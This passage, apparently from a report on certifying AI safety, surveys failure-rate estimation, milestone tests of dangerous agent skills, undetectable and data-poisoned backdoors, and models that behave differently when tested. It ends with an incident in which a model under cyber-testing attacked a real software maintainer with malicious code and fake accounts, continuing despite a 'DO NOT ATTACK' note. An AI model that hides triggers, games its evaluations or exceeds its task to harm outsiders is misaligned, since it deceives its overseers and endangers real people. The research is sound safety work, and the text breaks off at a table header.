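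Nazeri and colleagues also search the tree of replies, but only for harmful ones. They use the difference between the model's activations on examples of harmful and harmless replies to decide which branches to explore first. Whenever the grader marks a text as harmful, the program adds the text's probability to a running total. This total is a proven lower bound on the true chance of harm, however badly the search goes.

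In one test, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and any reply that named one of three acids counted as harmful. Within a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful reply and gave an upper bound of 5.2% on the chance of one. With the same budget, the search proved that the chance was at least 4 in 10 million. The true value could lie anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The lower bound would refute a certificate that claimed "below 1 in 10 million", but no lower bound can support a claim that a failure rate is low.

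### Estimating rates too low to sample

Other researchers try to estimate the failure rate itself, without proof, from far fewer samples. One method, importance sampling, uses an altered model that fails more often and then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a certain leaking reply once in a million times and the altered model gives it once in a hundred. Each appearance of the reply in the altered model's samples counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. If the reply appears 20 times in 2,000 samples, the estimate is 20 × 1/10,000 ÷ 2,000, or one in a million.

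Yang and colleagues create the altered model by training the original to fail more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. They tested the method on GPT-2 and on a version of Google's Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the "failures" were appearances of a particular token, because the team could calculate their true rate from the next-token probabilities. In one set of tests, GPT-2 wrote 50-token replies and the true failure rates were between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. About 1,100 samples were typically enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of ten in 95% of repeated runs, whereas ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even including the training of the altered model, the method needed about 950 times less computation.

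The result is a point estimate, not an upper bound. Suppose the clinic's model leaks names in two ways, by stating them and by spelling them backwards, each once in two million replies. If training makes only the plain names more common, nearly every run will report one in two million, half the true rate. The estimates are still correct on average across runs, because the rare run that produces a backwards name gives a much higher estimate. An assessor who does one run will almost certainly not see a backwards name. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't certify from the samples they observe that they have covered the failures they haven't observed. Multiplying the estimate by ten wouldn't give a reliable upper bound either, because they measured the method's accuracy on events whose true rates they knew.

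If an estimate of a failure rate is never negative and is right on average, it can exceed 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time, since otherwise its average would be too high. The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least one twentieth of the estimate. But the assessor needs an upper bound, and being right on average doesn't provide one. The estimate can fall far below the true rate, and may well be zero.

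Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into stages. An event with a probability of one in a million might become six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has occurred. The sampler copies the attempts that get furthest and continues from there instead of starting from the beginning each time.

Liu and colleagues apply this idea to partly written replies. At the start, every reply has an equal share of the total probability. After every few tokens, their program groups the replies by the model's activations or by a harm score. It copies replies in groups with few members and drops some from groups with many, keeping each group's total share the same. If a reply with a share of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each copy has a share of 0.001. The estimate is the total share of the finished replies that count as failures.

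For a small story-writing model, ordinary sampling with about a million replies gave a rate of 1.24 toxic stories per 100,000 for one prompt. The new method used about 14,000 replies per run, and with its best settings the runs averaged 1.25 per 100,000. But the variation between runs was larger than the estimate, and some runs gave an estimate of zero. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average estimate was 14% too low for disinformation, 16% too low for hateful content and 26% too high for illegal goods. Liu and colleagues prove that the method is right on average and describe how its errors behave as the number of samples grows without limit. Neither result gives an upper bound for a sample of a particular size.

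Liu and colleagues' method draws every token from the original model, so an assessor who later broadens the definition of failure can reuse the same samples. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold until about seven times as many stories counted as toxic, their estimates stayed within 15% of the reference value. Two methods that had concentrated their samples on the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low.

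Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting directly to a model's activations to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's first choice. Their sampler moves through possible activations in stages, each requiring the target token to score closer to its strongest competitor. This avoids searching through texts, which often finds no triggering input and so gives an estimate of zero. However, the method assumes that the activations follow a fitted curve, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. The tests covered only models of one to four layers. Parulekar and Liu say that their method estimates risk and doesn't certify safety.

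They also found that the best method depends on which mistakes matter most. An older technique, which tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities, did better than theirs under scoring rules that heavily penalised underestimates. Overestimating is the safer mistake for a certificate, but a method that tended to overestimate in one set of tests may not do so in the next.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often users get past a model's safety rules when a small share of them are hostile. It scores each message by how closely a safety classifier's activations resemble those of known attacks, and raises the required score in stages. Wang and colleagues prove a "high-probability upper envelope", which limits how far the estimate can rise above the true probability, given an assumption about the estimate at each stage. As with importance sampling, this yields a lower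 bound on the failure rate, although the term "upper envelope" is easy to misread as an upper bound on that rate.

The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average when at least 1 in 1,000 users was hostile, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The last step uses labelled attacks to correct the estimate, partly by measuring the share of them that the score detects. If real attackers use a method missing from those examples, the correction will be wrong.

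Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast a model's behaviour in deployment from a smaller test. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, the method starts with how often each query produces the unwanted behaviour when repeated many times. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict how the risk grows with the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in a million tries, the worst of 1,000 once in 100,000, and the worst of 10,000 once in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million queries will produce it about once in 100 tries.

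A developer can use such a forecast to anticipate a problem that no test has yet shown. But the forecast is an extrapolation and, like RoMA's normal curve, can miss a rare input that breaks the pattern. Nazeri and colleagues note that the forecasts have no theoretical guarantee.

Only one of these methods gives an upper bound that a safety certificate could use:

| Source | What varies | Result | Upper bound on the failure rate? |
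|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Proven bounds on both sides | Yes |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Proven lower bound | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Point estimate | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Point estimate | No |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | Point estimate | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Messages from ordinary and hostile users | Point estimate with a lower bound | No |
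| Jones and colleagues | Queries | Forecast | No |

The other methods can still help an assessor decide where to look. A high estimate is a good reason to refuse a certificate, and several of the methods produce examples of the failure, which the developer can use to fix the model.

### Agents that keep trying

A person who doesn't get a forbidden answer can ask again. If each try succeeds with a probability of at most p, whatever happened on earlier tries, then the probability that at least one of n tries succeeds is at most n × p. To keep this probability below 1% over 1,000 tries, p must be no more than 1 in 100,000. An agent working on a long task also gets many tries, but it has to succeed at several steps, and its chances depend on how much progress it loses when a step fails.

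Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* how much this matters for a common type of safety test. Developers want to know whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources and setting up its own servers. Complete successes are rare, so testers divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one and let it try several times. If every try fails, the result is called a "clean sheet". Mary Phuong and colleagues obtained one in 2024 for a task with four milestones, when two of Google's Gemini models each failed all ten tries at every milestone.

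Suppose an assessor wants to use this record to certify, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. An attempt here means one try at one milestone, not a run through the whole task. If the agent passes each milestone with the same probability p, 40 failures in a row give a zero-failure bound of 8.8% on p, so the record can't rule out values of p up to that level. The probabilities could also differ between milestones, but that would make four successes in a row less likely.

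If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. The chance of such a run starting at a given attempt is 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000. The run could start at any of B − 3 places in B attempts, so the total chance is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raise this limit to 185 with a computer-assisted proof that accounts for the attempts used up by failed runs.

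If the agent keeps its progress, a failure uses up only one attempt, and the agent needs four successes, which don't have to be consecutive. At a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11. The same clean test result therefore supports only 10 attempts. At this rate, an agent that kept its progress would have a 98% chance of finishing the task within 100 attempts, compared with less than 0.6% if it had to start over after each failure.

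The difference grows with the number of attempts. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, an assessor would need about 1,200 clean tests if a failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if it erases none. This is because an agent that starts over after each failure has a chance of roughly B × p^k of finishing k milestones in B attempts, while one that keeps its progress has a chance of roughly (B × p)^k / k!, where k! is 1 × 2 × … × k. As long as the risk is small, doubling the number of attempts at a four-milestone task doubles the risk for the first agent and multiplies it by 16 for the second.

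Many tasks fall between these extremes because the agent can save its progress at certain points. Suppose it must pass three milestones without a failure to reach a checkpoint, and then one more to finish. Given enough time, it will almost certainly pass the last milestone, so testing that milestone provides little information about the total risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the assessor should divide nearly all the tests equally among the three milestones before the checkpoint.

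All these figures assume, without the tests checking it, that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment is never higher than its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues list several ways this could fail. For example, the agent may reach a milestone in a better position than the testers prepared, or it may improve with practice. Their model also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone. They cite Axel Højmark and colleagues, who reported that estimates based on milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

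A hidden common cause can make the assumption false even if the average success rates are correct. Suppose that in 5% of deployments the agent has an administrator's password and passes every milestone, while in the rest it passes none. From a fresh start, its success rate at each milestone is 5%. The model would estimate the risk of passing two milestones in two attempts as 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, but the true risk is 5%.

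The assessor also has to decide which of the two limits applies to the agent. An agent that can save files or leave itself notes may keep much of its progress after a failure, unless the operator wipes its workspace each time. If it does keep its progress, the limit of 169 attempts would be too high. If the notes also help the agent do better on its next attempt, even the limit of 10 may be too high.

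## Hidden triggers that inspection cannot rule out

The failures in the last two sections happen by chance or after many attempts, but somebody chooses a hidden trigger deliberately and can pick one that no tester is likely to send. Suppose the clinic's model lists patients' names whenever a message contains a certain code of 12 letters and digits. There are 36^12, or about 5 × 10^18, such codes. An assessor who sent 3 billion messages, each with a different random code, would have less than one chance in a billion of including the right one.

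Clean tests would still support the rate claim, because patients almost never type the code and the leak rate in ordinary use is low. But they provide almost no evidence about whether the model has the trigger, because a model with it is about as likely to pass 3 billion ordinary tests as the same model without it. An assessor who put the chance of a trigger at 5% before the tests should therefore still put it at 5% afterwards.

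The claim that a model contains no hidden trigger covers every code, phrase, writing style or pattern of pixels that could serve as one. Wurm's results show that checking even a limited version of this claim is very hard for some networks. Cryptographers have gone further, proving that in certain kinds of network a trainer can leave a trigger that no practical inspection will reveal.

### Black-box and white-box undetectability

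*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. The trigger is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell this model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, a definition that in practice covers almost any method an assessor could use on a large model.

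*Black-box undetectability* means that an assessor with only black-box access cannot tell the altered model from the original. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is possible for classifiers of any type and size. They assume only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), an assumption that nearly all of modern cryptography shares. If it holds, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the two models differ. Seeing some triggered inputs, for example after an incident, doesn't help anyone produce new ones. Black-box tests therefore can't support a general claim that a model has no trigger, however many the assessor runs.

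*White-box undetectability* means that the assessor can't tell the models apart even with the architecture and all the weights. The theorems for this case cover only networks with a single hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never adjusts. For networks with cosine units, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that certain lattice problems are hard. These problems involve finding short vectors in a grid with very many dimensions, and much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on their difficulty. For ReLU networks, they assume that the planted clique problem is hard, which means finding a group of mutually connected points that someone has hidden in a random graph.

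Language models have many layers, and training normally adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the white-box result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such triggers would survive further training. The altered training run differs from an unaltered one only in its random numbers, so a training record would have to include the random numbers as well as the program and the data.

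The white-box theorem also limits what an assessor can prove about robustness. In an altered network, every input has a close neighbour that gets the opposite answer, so a sound verifier would never certify local robustness at that distance. If an efficient verifier regularly certified the honest networks, an assessor could use its verdicts to tell them from the altered ones, which the theorem rules out. So no sound and efficient verifier can regularly certify the honest networks, even if they are perfectly robust.

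### An assessor with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for one class of deep networks, even an assessor with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess whether training was honest or altered. They compare the two training procedures by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the procedures give to any set of outcomes.

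Suppose the distance is 0.03 and 90% of honestly trained models would pass some test. Then between 87% and 93% of altered models would pass it too, whatever the test is. If a coin toss decides which kind of model the assessor receives, the assessor can guess correctly at most 51.5% of the time, no matter how long they compute.

In the theorem, the first layer turns n input numbers into a shorter list of m numbers, and the distance is roughly proportional to √(m/n). When n is a million and m is a thousand, this is about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that a simple test can achieve an advantage of about this size. An assessor with many models from the same trainer could combine these slight differences, but a certificate usually concerns one model.

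The key in this theorem is used to change any input into a different one that produces almost the same output, not to reverse decisions. A face-recognition system that compares such outputs could then treat two different pictures as the same person.

*Backdoor strength* measures how much the key helps. It is the smallest difference in output that anyone without the key can efficiently achieve between two different inputs, divided by the largest difference left when the holder uses the key. At a strength of 1,000, the outputs of an outsider's closest pair are 1,000 times as far apart as those of the key holder's worst pair. At a strength of 1 or less, the key gives no advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the backdoor in the 2022 white-box result for cosine networks has a strength below 1, because outsiders can find stronger manipulations without the key. In their own theorem,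 the strength grows roughly as 2^(n/m), reduced by factors that depend on the rest of the network.

Undetectability here needs no cryptographic assumption, but the claim about strength assumes that lattice problems are hard. An assessor with unlimited computing power could find the key by trying every possibility. But honestly trained networks of this kind also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, so finding such a pair wouldn't show that anyone had planted it.

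The theorem has three restrictions:

- The first layer must consist of random numbers from a normal distribution, must shorten the input, and must stay fixed during training.
- The remaining layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much.
- The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

The first restriction excludes ordinary language models, whose first layer changes during training. The second excludes networks with ordinary ReLUs, which can erase differences completely. It also excludes most classifiers, because they reduce a long list of numbers to a few scores. The third is mild, since digital images already meet it.

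Bogdanov and colleagues built a network within these limits that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers. A simple classifier using those lists was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so networks of this class can be useful. But the first layer reduces 784 numbers only to 256, so √(m/n) is about 0.57 and the theorem gives no useful assurance that this trigger is undetectable. The team leaves the exact distance to future work. In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the triggers had a strength of about a billion, but the team acknowledges that triggers this strong are not statistically undetectable.

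Other researchers have extended these results to more kinds of models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues proved in 2026 that triggers in some pretrained image classifiers can be undetectable to efficient assessors. Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues did this for some language models in 2024, but even the versions of those models without a trigger must contain deliberately scrambled circuits. For ordinary language models, nobody has proved that white-box inspection must fail or found a method that is guaranteed to succeed.

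### Removing a trigger without finding it

An operator may not need to detect a trigger to be safe from it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Their method works out the answer to an input from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen inputs, and never relies on the model's answer to the original input.

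Suppose the correct answers follow a linear formula. The operator chooses two random points on a straight line through the real input, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the two answers back to the real input. If the points are one and two steps along the line from the real input and the answers are 5 and 7, the answer for the real input is 3. The operator must choose the points so that each one, taken separately, is a typical random input. An accurate model is then right about most of them, even if someone has tampered with its answer to the real input. The operator repeats the procedure and takes the median, so that occasional wrong answers have little effect.

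The guarantee requires the model to be accurate on random inputs, which the operator can check with a small sample. It assumes nothing else about the model, but the correct answers must be close to a simple function, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The theorems also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known set. Extending the line also magnifies errors. With 100 input variables, the basic theorem guarantees answers within 0.1 only if the model is within 0.00005 on most inputs.

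The right reply to a patient's message doesn't follow such a formula, so the method can't yet help the clinic. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models. Where the method applies, the certificate should name the whole system, including the correction step, because the model itself may still have a trigger.

### Triggers that enter through training data

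The white-box theorems concern trainers who control the weights or the random numbers used to set them. A trigger can also enter through bad examples in the training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a trigger planted this way can't have the same protection if the examples' labels are the only source of information about the trigger.

Suppose a rule determines which inputs are triggers, and a model learns the rule from labelled examples well enough to apply it to new inputs. An assessor with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same training procedure and expect to get a model that applies the rule equally well. Because the procedure is a method for learning the rule, this kind of training can't have installed a rule that no efficient method can learn.

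Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Under one secret rule, a list of 16 numbers was a trigger if the number in a certain position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the models applied the rule to new lists with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the assessor's copies reached 85 to 93%. Under a second rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, the models and the copies both stayed at about 50%, no better than chance. But these models still classified 82 to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many individual triggers. Showing that a model hasn't learned a general rule therefore doesn't rule out triggers.

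The larger difficulty is obtaining examples. Kaneko tried an existing search tool on triggers that required particular words to appear together. For one or two words, the examples it produced were as useful as correctly labelled ones, but for ten words, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact response that the trigger produced, which an assessor usually wouldn't know.

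Sometimes the weights reveal part of a trigger without any examples. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares the weights of a suspect fine-tuned model, which has been trained further for a particular task, with those of the trusted model it came from. For each token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on that token, and how unusual this is compared with a few clean fine-tuned models. It then reports the most unusual token.

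The reported token belonged to the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases, on two models with about 360 million parameters each. Even if these cases were a random sample of such triggers, the miss rate could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. Khilar also found that a trainer who knows the method can hide a trigger from it without making the trigger less effective. Khilar did not test models much larger than a billion parameters. Finding no suspicious token is therefore only weak evidence that the model is clean. If the method reports one, the assessor can try likely phrases containing it and confirm the trigger by running the model.

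Given these results, an assessor could instead examine the narrower claim that a particular process introduced no trigger. Suppose a contractor fine-tuned a trusted model for the clinic on 50,000 example conversations. If the assessor has all of them, and a training record shows that nothing else influenced the changes to the weights, then any examples that taught the model a trigger are in that set. The assessor can search 50,000 replies for patients' names instead of trying every possible message. Finding none would support the claim that the fine-tuning data contained no direct example of a leak. It would not rule out triggers already in the original model, or harmful behaviour learned from examples that looked harmless.

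### Ruling out triggers of a stated form

An assessor can also limit the claim to triggers of a particular form, regardless of how they got into the network. Pham and Sun do this for small image patches in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022). They check whether any 3-by-3-pixel square, placed in the same position on every image, makes a classifier give a chosen answer for at least a set share of images, such as 90%.

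One method combines proof with sampling. The assessor repeatedly draws five images at random and uses a verifier to try to prove that no patch works on all five, whatever its position and pixel values. A trigger that works on 90% of images would work on all five in at least 0.9^5, or 59%, of draws, so the verifier could succeed in at most 41%. If it succeeds clearly more often than that, the assessor can rule out such a trigger at a stated confidence level.

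For one small classifier of handwritten digits, 95 draws were enough to rule out a trigger for the answer "0". Pham and Sun tried this setting on six small networks, ruling out triggers for all ten answers on three of them and for nine answers on a fourth. In a separate experiment, they proved for 455 of 510 combinations of network and answer that no patch worked on every usable image in a fixed set of 100. This claim is weaker because a patch could still work on all but one of the usable images.

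They also found patches that worked at least 80% of the time on a network that nobody had tampered with. This kind of certificate therefore covers accidental triggers as well as planted ones. It doesn't cover larger patches or triggers that vary from image to image.

Randomised smoothing supports a similar claim about the size of a trigger. A trigger within the certified radius cannot change the smoothed classifier's answer, whoever trained the network, although that answer may be wrong.

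For the clinic, the assessor could test for triggers that are a single token at the start of a message. The assessor draws 3,000 real messages at random, puts each of the 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary in front of each message, and has the program always choose the most probable next token. If none of the 300 million replies contains a name, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages can be made to cause a leak by adding a single token at the start. Testing two-token triggers this way would take 30 trillion replies, and a code of 12 random letters and digits is usually longer than two tokens.

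## Arguments that alignment as a whole cannot be certified

People who ask whether a model is safe usually want to know whether it is aligned, not only whether it lacks one kind of trigger. An aligned model acts as people intend in every situation, including those nobody has tested. This is a dispositional claim, and some researchers argue that no assessor can ever certify it. One argument comes from computability theory, the study of which questions a computer can answer. Another, from statistics, is that a model can behave well in tests and very differently elsewhere. The computability argument is mathematically stronger but less relevant to certifying one particular model.

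### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Henry Rice extended this result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

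The proof turns a question about halting into a question about behaviour. Take the clinic's requirement that no reply ever contains a patient's name. For any program M and input i, someone could write a chatbot that handles every message in two steps:

1. Run M on i and ignore the result.
2. If M finishes, reply with a patient's name.

If M finishes on i, the chatbot leaks a name. If M runs forever, the chatbot never replies and so never leaks. A verifier that gave the right verdict on every chatbot would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A chatbot that never replies fails some properties, such as "always gives a polite reply". For these, the chatbot gives a polite reply in step 2 instead of leaking a name, and the same argument works.

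Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They suppose there is a perfect "judge", a program that reads an input and an output and decides whether the output is aligned. Even with this judge, no verifier can decide for every AI system whether the judge would approve all its outputs. For any proposed verifier, they also describe a system that contains a copy of it, runs the copy on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, misbehaving if the verdict is "aligned". They acknowledge that they are restating established theorems.

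In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite their own code. Even if an assessor has shown that the present version is safe, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether the next version will be. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI system can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be a general system and need its own supervisor.

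### A fixed network is a finite object

Rice's theorem rules out a single verifier that works for all programs, but a certificate concerns one model. A network with fixed weights, finite precision and a limit on message length has a finite number of possible inputs. If the program always takes the most probable token and stops after 500 tokens, every run ends. An assessor could in principle run the model on every input and check whether it has the property being certified. Melo and colleagues themselves note that 2^L runs settle the question for an input of L bits, so it is decidable.

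Trying every input is also hopeless in practice. The clinic's model has 10^1000 possible messages of 200 tokens, and a billion machines each testing a billion messages a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^35 of them. Verifiers can do far better than this, as the proof for the vancomycin controller shows, but Wurm's results imply that they will still be slow on the hardest networks. The obstacle for a fixed network is therefore computing time, which better verifiers and networks designed for verification can reduce, though neither can make an undecidable question decidable.

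Rice's theorem also allows for a verifier that is sound but incomplete. If such a verifier reaches no verdict on a developer's system, the developer can redesign the system until the proof succeeds.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system is decidable, but objects that this result applies only to that system. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Therefore, no method can confirm every true safety guarantee that covers all finite configurations at once, and a system that modifies itself may move from one configuration to another.

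This objection is correct, but it affects certificates less than it might seem to. A certificate covers one set of weights and lapses when they change, so the assessor can examine the next version once it exists instead of predicting it. A developer could also build a system that changes itself only after a sound verifier has approved the change. Such a system would reject some safe improvements, and Gumbau Mezquita regards losses of this kind as an unavoidable consequence of the guarantee.

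### Agents with memory and tools

The theorem becomes relevant again when the model is part of an agent. A program then runs the model repeatedly, and between runs the model can write files, read them back and start other programs. If its storage can grow without limit, the agent can carry out any computation, and the messages it receives can contain any program. An assessor who examines only this agent therefore still has to consider all programs, because any of them could be an input.

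Suppose a message asks the clinic's agent to run an attached program and publish the appointment list when the program finishes. The program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. An agent that follows the instructions will leak the list only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is false. No method can determine, for every program that could be attached to such a message, whether the agent will leak the list.

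A real computer has limited storage, so a program that runs on it alone must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But even one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so this limit doesn't help the assessor.

### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues propose that developers avoid undecidability by building systems from components and operations already proved to preserve the desired property, and by making sure that every system halts. A counter could end each task after a fixed number of steps. Alternatively, the system could always end in one of a few final states, perhaps 32, which human experts could inspect individually. With a step limit, the clinic's agent would stop searching for an even number after a known time, and the assessor could find out what it does by running it.

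Melo and colleagues point out that a system that halts need not be aligned. Halting makes it decidable whether the system is aligned, but the answer may still take far too long to compute. They suggest about 2^80 possibilities, instead of 2^1,000,000, as a manageable target for exhaustive checks. A million machines, each checking a billion cases a second, would need about 38 years to check 2^80 cases, and there are more than 2^80 possible messages of just five tokens.

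Their proposed filter is more practical. The system passes each output to the judge and replaces any that the judge rejects with a harmless standard reply. For the clinic, a short program could compare every reply with the register and replace any that contains a full name with "Sorry, I can't help with that." An assessor could then certify that no reply contains a full name, for messages of any length, by checking only the filter.

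However, the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and nobody has written a judge for alignment. The clinic's filter would miss whatever any search for registered names misses. It would also let through a first name in one reply and the surname in the next, because it checks replies one at a time.

Computability theory therefore does not rule out certifying precisely specified properties of bounded systems. The statistical argument is harder to avoid, because it applies to any model, even a small and fixed one, that the assessor can test on only some of its possible inputs.

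### Models that behave alike under test

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. If two people always stand on the scales together, repeated weighing gives an ever more precise figure for their total weight but never reveals what either of them weighs. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether a model's alignment is identifiable from tests, using these definitions:

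- *Evaluation regime (E):* a test procedure, which can produce only a finite set of conversations.
- *Alignment hypothesis (θ):* a complete account of how the model would behave in every possible conversation.
- *Signal (z):* anything the model can observe that is statistically related to whether it is under test, such as the wording of its instructions.
- *Policy, π(a | h, z):* the probability that the model gives reply a after conversation h when the signal is z.

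A model is evaluation-aware, in this technical sense, if its replies depend on such a signal, whether or not it has any thoughts about being tested. Two hypotheses are equivalent under E if they assign the same probability to every possible test record.

The theorem assumes that the tests cover only a finite set of conversations, that policies may depend on the signal, and that two hypotheses give the same policy in every tested conversation but different policies elsewhere. It follows that no test in E can determine which of the two hypotheses is true.

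For the proof, write the probability of a test record as a product:

P(message 1) · π(reply 1) · P(message 2) · π(reply 2) · …

The full probability is the average of this product over the possible signals. The tester's procedure determines the probability of each message, so that probability is the same under both hypotheses. The probability of each reply is also the same, by assumption. Every record is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses, and no score, grader or statistical test based on the records can distinguish them better than guessing. A clean result narrows the possibilities only to a class of models that behave alike under test, and that class may contain both aligned and misaligned models.

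Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, visible guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut unless it sees guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When only half of the layouts had guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama language model to follow one rule when its instructions marked a test and another when they marked real use, so ordinary training can produce a model that behaves differently in tests.

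### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is easy to prove because it assumes that two hypotheses agree on every test and differ elsewhere, which is already most of the conclusion that the tests miss the difference. A hidden trigger would satisfy that assumption even if the model could not recognise a test.

The problem is worse when a model's behavior depends on signs that it is being tested, because the model can then behave differently on ordinary messages. The clinic's rate claim can still be true of a model with a secret 12-character trigger, but it would be false of a model that passes every test yet leaks names whenever a message seems to come from a real patient.

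Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional. It doesn't show that any existing model behaves this way, or that a model that did would be trying to deceive anyone. The model may have learned to rely on a feature that was always present in tests. Tests are still useful for finding failures. The theorem covers only evidence from behaviour, so evidence from inside the network might still distinguish the two kinds of model.

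Exact agreement on every test is also a demanding assumption. Suppose a model leaks a name in 1 reply in 10 when it treats a message as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak, and the model has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without one. More generally, if the model treats a share u of the tests as real use, and those tests are otherwise typical of real use, a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate under test becomes a bound of 0.1%/u on the failure rate in real use. That bound is 0.2% if u is 50% and 10% if u is 1%, but u is difficult to determine.

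Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change. It depends on the mutual information, I, between what the model observes and whether it is under test. If tests and real use are equally likely, I ranges from 0, when the observations reveal nothing, to 0.69, when they always give the answer away. The probability of any kind of reply can then differ between tests and real use by at most

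√(2I).

To guarantee a difference of no more than 0.1 percentage points, *I* would have to be at most 0.0000005, less than a millionth of its maximum. To rely on this limit, an assessor would have to remove almost every sign of testing.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July incident

Some of the evidence that real models respond to signs of testing comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people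 and organisations.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. During the attack, it described the maintainer as part of the simulation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model's attack. They resumed the task in a simulator after editing the model's notes in up to 16 places to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs. After the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the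 model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A model's answers about what is harmful are therefore a poor guide to what it will do.

The team then wrote 100 other simulated exercises and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why the models held back when they did. The GPT models come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic.

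| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
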